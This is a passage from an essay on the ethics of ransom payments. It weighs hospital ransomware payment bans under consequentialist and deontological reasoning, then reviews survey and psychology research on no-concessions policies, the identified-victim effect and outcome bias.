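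0.6 > 1.4 × *r*/(1 − *r*)

This holds until *r* reaches 0.3, compared with about 0.75 for the aid worker. The limit is lower because most ransomed hostages come home, whereas much of the damage to a hospital happens whether it pays or not. But *r* may also be lower, because the gang attacks whoever it can around the world, and one hospital's payment may have little influence on whom it attacks next. An act consequentialist could easily conclude that this hospital should pay, particularly if its backups have failed.

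A rule consequentialist has to compare the ban with its alternatives. Suppose criminals lock the computers of ten British hospitals a year. In eight of the attacks, an average of one patient dies per attack, and paying would save 0.25 lives. In the other two, where the backups have failed, six patients die per attack, and paying would save two. Across all ten attacks, the average is two deaths and 0.6 lives saved by paying, the same as in the single case.

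| Rule | Deaths if it prevents no attacks | Deaths if it prevents 20% | Deaths if it prevents 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals always pay | 14 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| No hospital pays | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Hospitals pay only when backups have failed | 16 | 12.8 | 9.6 |

A flat ban saves lives only if it prevents more than 30% of the attacks. That is a lot to expect if most attackers don't choose their victims. A ban with an exception has to prevent only 12.5%. But the exception also gives criminals a reason to destroy the backups and endanger as many patients as possible, because that is how they can get paid. Ramban raised the same objection to an exception for captives in mortal danger, and it is at least as strong for hospitals, since almost any attack on a hospital puts somebody's life at risk.

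A ban with the exception is still better than a flat ban if the exception doesn't weaken deterrence too much. If a flat ban would prevent 40% of attacks, the ban with the exception would have to prevent more than 25% to do better. One respondent to the consultation suggested allowing payment only under tight regulation, with high-level approval, and when it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. An official who approves payments can check whether the backups have really failed, which a frightened hospital director may not do. The official would have to decide within hours rather than weeks. Based on the little evidence there is about deterrence, I would include the exception.

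For a deontologist, the hospital owes its patients a duty of care that it doesn't owe strangers. Most patients never accepted this risk, unlike an aid worker who takes a dangerous posting. Refusing to pay allows patients to come to harm but doesn't use them as a means, since the hospital would be glad if they all recovered without the decryption key. The objection that paying makes the hospital complicit is weaker than it would be with an armed group, unless the gang also works for a hostile state.

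When a state bans ransom payments, it both refuses to pay and prevents others from paying. Forbidding a public hospital to pay is mostly a decision about the state's own money. The state needs a stronger justification to stop a private power company from spending its own money when people on home ventilators may die in the blackout, and an exception for danger to life matters more in that case.

Penalties raise the same problem as punishing a hostage's mother. Many respondents feared that penalties would turn victims into criminals and discourage reporting. A fine on a hospital that paid would take money from the patients the payment was meant to protect. Penalizing the director personally would avoid that, but it could punish someone who broke the law only because patients were about to die.

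A state that bans ransom payments also has a duty to make paying less necessary. Consultation respondents asked for money to replace old systems and for help with backups. The government is spending £154 million on cyber defences generally. But the £90 million it announced to support the payment ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, and the ban will burden hospitals most.

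## Common errors in judging ransom cases

A person with a sound moral theory can still misjudge the aid worker's case by considering only half of it. Most people learn about kidnappings from the news, which seldom explains how likely a ransom is to free the hostage or what her captors would do with the money. Public opinion matters because an elected government may break its no-concessions policy if voters want a hostage home. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) reports three studies of how people form these opinions, with 1,547 American participants in total.

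### What people consider and what they leave out

In Study 1, 301 people recruited through a paid survey website read only that terrorists abduct people and threaten to kill them unless the authorities concede. They then rated the statement "The government should never concede to terrorist demands" from 1 (full disagreement) to 7 (full agreement). The average rating was 4.96. Older and more conservative people agreed somewhat more. The participants leaned liberal, so the average for all Americans may be higher.

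The participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Ninety-four of them, about a third, wrote that concessions would lead to more attacks or demands. Only 25 wrote about saving the hostages' lives, and four imagined being a hostage or a hostage's relative. The researchers then sorted 268 people by the reasons they gave.

| Reasons given | People | Average agreement with "never concede" |
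|---|---|---|
| Only against conceding | 115 | 6.12 |
| Only for conceding | 24 | 3.67 |
| Both, or a wish to decide case by case | 129 | 4.14 |

Just over half of these people mentioned only one side, and nearly five times as many gave only reasons against conceding as gave only reasons for it. Mertes and colleagues conclude that most people have an incomplete picture of the dilemma. The answers alone don't quite show that, because someone filling in a five-minute survey may consider several reasons but write down only the main one.

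Study 2 was a better test. If people already know what concessions do, telling them about one effect shouldn't change their answers. The researchers randomly divided 417 new participants into four groups. One group read nothing about the effects of concessions, one read that concessions make a safe release more likely, one read that they encourage more abductions, and one read both. All ratings below use the same 7-point scale.

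| Information given | Agreement with "never concede" | Likelihood of release after a concession | Likelihood of further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 3.17 | 6.05 |
| Benefits only | 4.46 | 4.06 | 5.59 |
| Costs only | 5.46 | 3.14 | 5.99 |
| Benefits and costs | 4.80 | 3.87 | 5.72 |

Reading about the benefits lowered agreement by about a point, but reading about the costs had almost no effect. Mertes and colleagues infer that people already expected concessions to cause more attacks but doubted that captors would keep their word. The likelihood ratings fit this explanation, though people who already rated further attacks at 6 out of 7 could not have raised their rating much.

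People who read the paragraph on benefits also expected fewer further attacks, although it didn't mention attacks. They may have been revising a general impression of the captors instead of making two separate forecasts. If so, somebody who decides that the aid worker's captors are reasonable men may underestimate the harm they will do with $1 million.

### How hostage cases differ from trolley problems

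Psychologists mostly study moral dilemmas with trolley problems, such as the bystander's choice between one worker and five. Mertes and colleagues give three reasons why the results may not apply to hostages:

- People treat the trolley as an abstract puzzle and sometimes find it funny, but real governments often face hostage-takings.
- The puzzle gives all the relevant facts, while news reports about a kidnapping leave many out.
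- The bystander knows what pulling the lever will do. A taker may kill a hostage after collecting the ransom, or release her without one.

Trolley problems also give people no practice at weighing incentives, since diverting one trolley doesn't make runaway trolleys more common.

For Study 3, Mertes and colleagues wrote a more realistic dilemma that happens to be close to the aid worker's. Terrorists have abducted a journalist and will kill him unless his government pays $1 million. Nobody can attempt a rescue because nobody knows where he is, and the group has a reputation for keeping its agreements. The 829 participants read versions that differed in three ways:

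- The group would probably spend the money on more attacks, or on supporting its communities.
- A poll showed that most people believed human life should be saved whenever possible, or that most people opposed granting terrorists' demands.
- A petition urged the government to pay, or urged it not to pay.

Participants rated the appropriateness of paying at 4.92 out of 7 when the money would support communities and 4.22 when it would fund attacks. The poll made a smaller difference (4.79 and 4.33). Both effects were modest, since what the money would buy accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings and the poll for about 2%. Agreement with "never concede" fell from 4.32 to 3.79 when the money would do no harm, but the poll had no clear effect on it.

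Whether the petition was for or against payment made the largest difference. The researchers counted people as supporting payment if they would sign a petition for it or would not sign one against it. The odds of supporting payment were about four times as high when support meant not signing. Their statistical model implies that, in the version least favourable to payment, about 37% of people would sign a petition to pay, while about 70% would decline to sign one against paying. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people avoid acting because they expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it. Some participants may also dislike signing petitions, and declining to sign one against a ransom is not the same as supporting payment.

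The study by Mertes and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that both utilitarian and deontological considerations affected people's judgements. People who object to complicity would also be more willing to pay if the money went to communities, even if they did not weigh the consequences. A poll tells people what others believe, so those who follow it may be conforming rather than respecting a duty. The study also varied only what the ransom would fund, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to the risk of encouraging kidnappers.

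### When the hostage is a relative

Opinions change much more when people imagine that they know the hostage. RUSI's *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal* reports a March 2020 survey that the British defence research institute ran with the polling company YouGov in Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Sweden and Denmark. In Britain, 58% opposed their government paying Islamist terrorists to release a British hostage, and 11% supported it. In every country, more people thought such payments should be illegal than thought they should not, by 58% to 15% in France and 46% to 23% in the United States.

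The pollsters then asked whether people would pay Islamist terrorists to free a relative, if they had the money and a way to deliver it. In all six countries, more people said yes than no. Telling them that paying was illegal lowered the share who would pay by about 5 to 15 percentage points, but didn't reverse the result.

Many respondents may not have contradicted themselves, although RUSI describes their answers as a contradiction between principle and practice. The pollsters asked what a government should do and then what the respondent would do, and a family may owe a hostage more than her government does. A person can also predict that she would pay without believing that it would be right. The tension is real for anyone who wants other families imprisoned for paying but would pay for her own relative. One test of her consistency is whether she would accept the same prison sentence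 for herself.

### Attending only to the identified victim

The first error is focusing on the hostage and forgetting the people her ransom may endanger. A typical sign is an argument for paying that would be the same whether the captors planned to spend the money on cars or bombs. Psychologists call the general tendency to help known people more than unknown ones the identified-victim effect.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested the identifiable victim effect without giving any personal details about the victims. In a laboratory game, people gave more to players who had lost money when those players had already been chosen at random than when they were about to be chosen. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that teaching donors about the effect made them less generous to an identified victim but no more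 generous to statistical victims.

Later research has found much weaker effects, or none. Lee and Feeley combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* and found a correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research and found no effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

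*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with real money and 3,671 people. Participants could keep 60 pence and give 10 to a child in need, or keep 50 and give 50. In the first experiment, when participants knew what their choice would do, 93% chose the equal split for a child already selected and 92% for one the researchers would select later. Adding a name, age and photograph in the second experiment didn't increase giving either. However, the first experiment had little room to detect an increase above 92%.

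Stronger emotion also does not always lead to action. The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that identifying a victim made people feel more but not more willing to donate. Lake (2026) writes in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a report on a 2026 review of research on giving, that identifying a victim also failed to increase donations in field experiments.

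So the common claim that people will spend almost anything on a known victim and very little on unknown ones needs more caution than writers on ransom usually give it. These experiments involved small gifts to strangers, so they can't rule out a stronger effect when a hostage's face is on the news for months and her family is campaigning for her. But the American survey offers little evidence that sympathy for hostages dominates public opinion, since so few people mentioned the hostages' lives. The RUSI results suggest that a personal tie matters more than knowing who the victim is.

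A good check is to describe a possible later victim in as much detail as the aid worker. This also answers Singer's complaint that we never imagine ourselves as one of the people a ransom helps to kill. The charity's director could picture the colleague who will drive the same road next month and a boy who lives near the group's base, then ask whether she would still pay. If the 2007 result is right, just warning her against sympathy could make her care less about the aid worker without making her care more about the boy.

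Favouring the known person isn't always a mistake. *Sympathy and callousness* describes valuing lives equally as the norm "from a utilitarian perspective", but special duties or a comparison of individual complaints might justify favouring the known person. Merely having seen the aid worker's photograph does not justify it.

### Attending only to deterrence

The opposite error, which seems to have been more common among the Americans in Study 1, is to treat the hostage only as a means of deterring future kidnappers. Someone making this error argues that payment encourages kidnapping, without asking how likely the hostage is to die or how many kidnappings this refusal would prevent. Another sign of the error is that the argument wouldn't change if the demand fell from $1 million to $1,000.

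A reader can check for this error by writing down what will probably happen to the aid worker under each option before considering anybody else. On the figures used earlier, refusing raises her risk of not going free from 0.19 to 0.75, so refusing has to prevent enough harm to others to make up for that increase.

A person may still conclude that the charity should refuse, and her reason may even be complicity rather than deterrence. But she should be able to say how refusing will probably harm the aid worker and why she thinks that harm is justified.

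### Treating a disputed forecast as certain

People often state predictions as facts, such as "if we pay, they will do it again" and "if we pay, she will come home." In Study 2, the researchers told participants that recent studies had shown both effects of concessions. That was reasonable in an experiment about information, but both findings, including the one from Mertes's earlier work on casualties, are less settled than participants could have known. Mertes and colleagues also call the no-concessions policy an effective way to reduce hostage-taking, which Jenkins doubts.

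Participants in Study 3 made a different forecasting mistake. They read that the group would release the journalist if the government paid, but on average they rated the likelihood of his safe release at only 5.10 out of 7. Their suspicion of terrorists would often be sensible in real life, but here it led them to judge a different situation from the one described.

An analyst can check whether a judgment depends too heavily on a forecast by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest figures that the evidence allows. If only hostages are counted, the earlier calculation for the aid worker clearly supports paying at 0.25 further kidnappings per ransom, but not at 0.75. Someone who accepts that whole range can't settle the case by calculation alone, whether she supports or opposes paying.

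Another error is to hold predictions about the effects of payment to different standards of proof. A critic of ransoms may demand a controlled study before accepting that payment frees hostages, yet believe from a single anecdote that it causes kidnappings. Supporters of payment can make the reverse mistake. Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to refuse, because refusing also has uncertain results.

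### Judging a decision by its outcome

If a charity pays a ransom for an aid worker and the captors kill her anyway, many people will say it was foolish to pay. If it refuses and she escapes, they will praise its firmness. Either judgement could be wrong, because the charity had to decide before it knew what would happen.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this error in five studies. Undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and gambles, and knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They still rated the same thinking as better when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692. FORRT records the replication as successful, so the evidence for outcome bias is stronger than the evidence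 for the identified-victim effect.

Outcome bias is easy to fall into when judging ransom cases. If 19% of ransomed hostages don't go free, nearly one in five decisions to pay will look bad afterwards, however good the reasons were. Likewise, one in four refusals will look wise if 25% of hostages go free without a ransom.

A person shows outcome bias when learning the result of a decision changes her opinion of it, even though the result is not evidence of what the decision makers knew. Israelis who now condemn the Shalit exchange because of what Sinwar later did can check for this bias by asking what they would have thought of the exchange if he had retired from politics. The officials were still responsible for risks they could have foreseen in 2011.

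An organisation can avoid judging a decision by its outcome if it records its options, estimates and reasons beforehand, then asks a reviewer to assess that record without knowing how the case ended. Outcomes do matter once there are enough of them to test the estimates. If captors killed eight of ten hostages after payment, an estimated 19% risk of death would look badly wrong, and the organisation should revise it before the next case.

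### What studies of opinion cannot settle

None of these studies can show whether the charity should pay. A politician can learn something about the next election from a finding that most people favour refusal, but the majority can be mistaken. If older people favour refusal more, we still can't tell from that whether age has made them wiser or more rigid.

In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) asked German-speaking participants, mostly students, to judge dilemmas based on real events. On a 7-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated giving in to Schleyer's kidnappers at 2.84 and paying a ransom for ten hostages in the Sahara at 3.92. Those ratings don't show that Schmidt was right to refuse. Körner and Deutsch classify giving in as deontological and refusing as utilitarian, but they say these labels describe the options, not how participants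 reasoned. Someone could refuse out of duty, or pay because she expected payment to save more lives.

Showing that a judgement changes easily doesn't prove it wrong. A person who drops "never concede" after learning that paying a ransom often gets the hostage released may be correcting an error. If a photograph would have changed her mind, that is a reason to re-examine her judgement. But we first have to decide which influences are irrelevant, and we can't decide that from surveys. People say they would act very differently if the hostage were their own daughter, and moral theories disagree about how much that should matter.

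Mertes and colleagues suggest that governments could win more support for a concession by explaining that it makes a safe release more likely. In their experiment, that information alone lowered agreement with "never concede" by 1.04 points, compared with 0.70 when participants also read about the risk of more abductions. A government could therefore gain some support by leaving out the risk, but doing so would not protect the people the ransom endangered.
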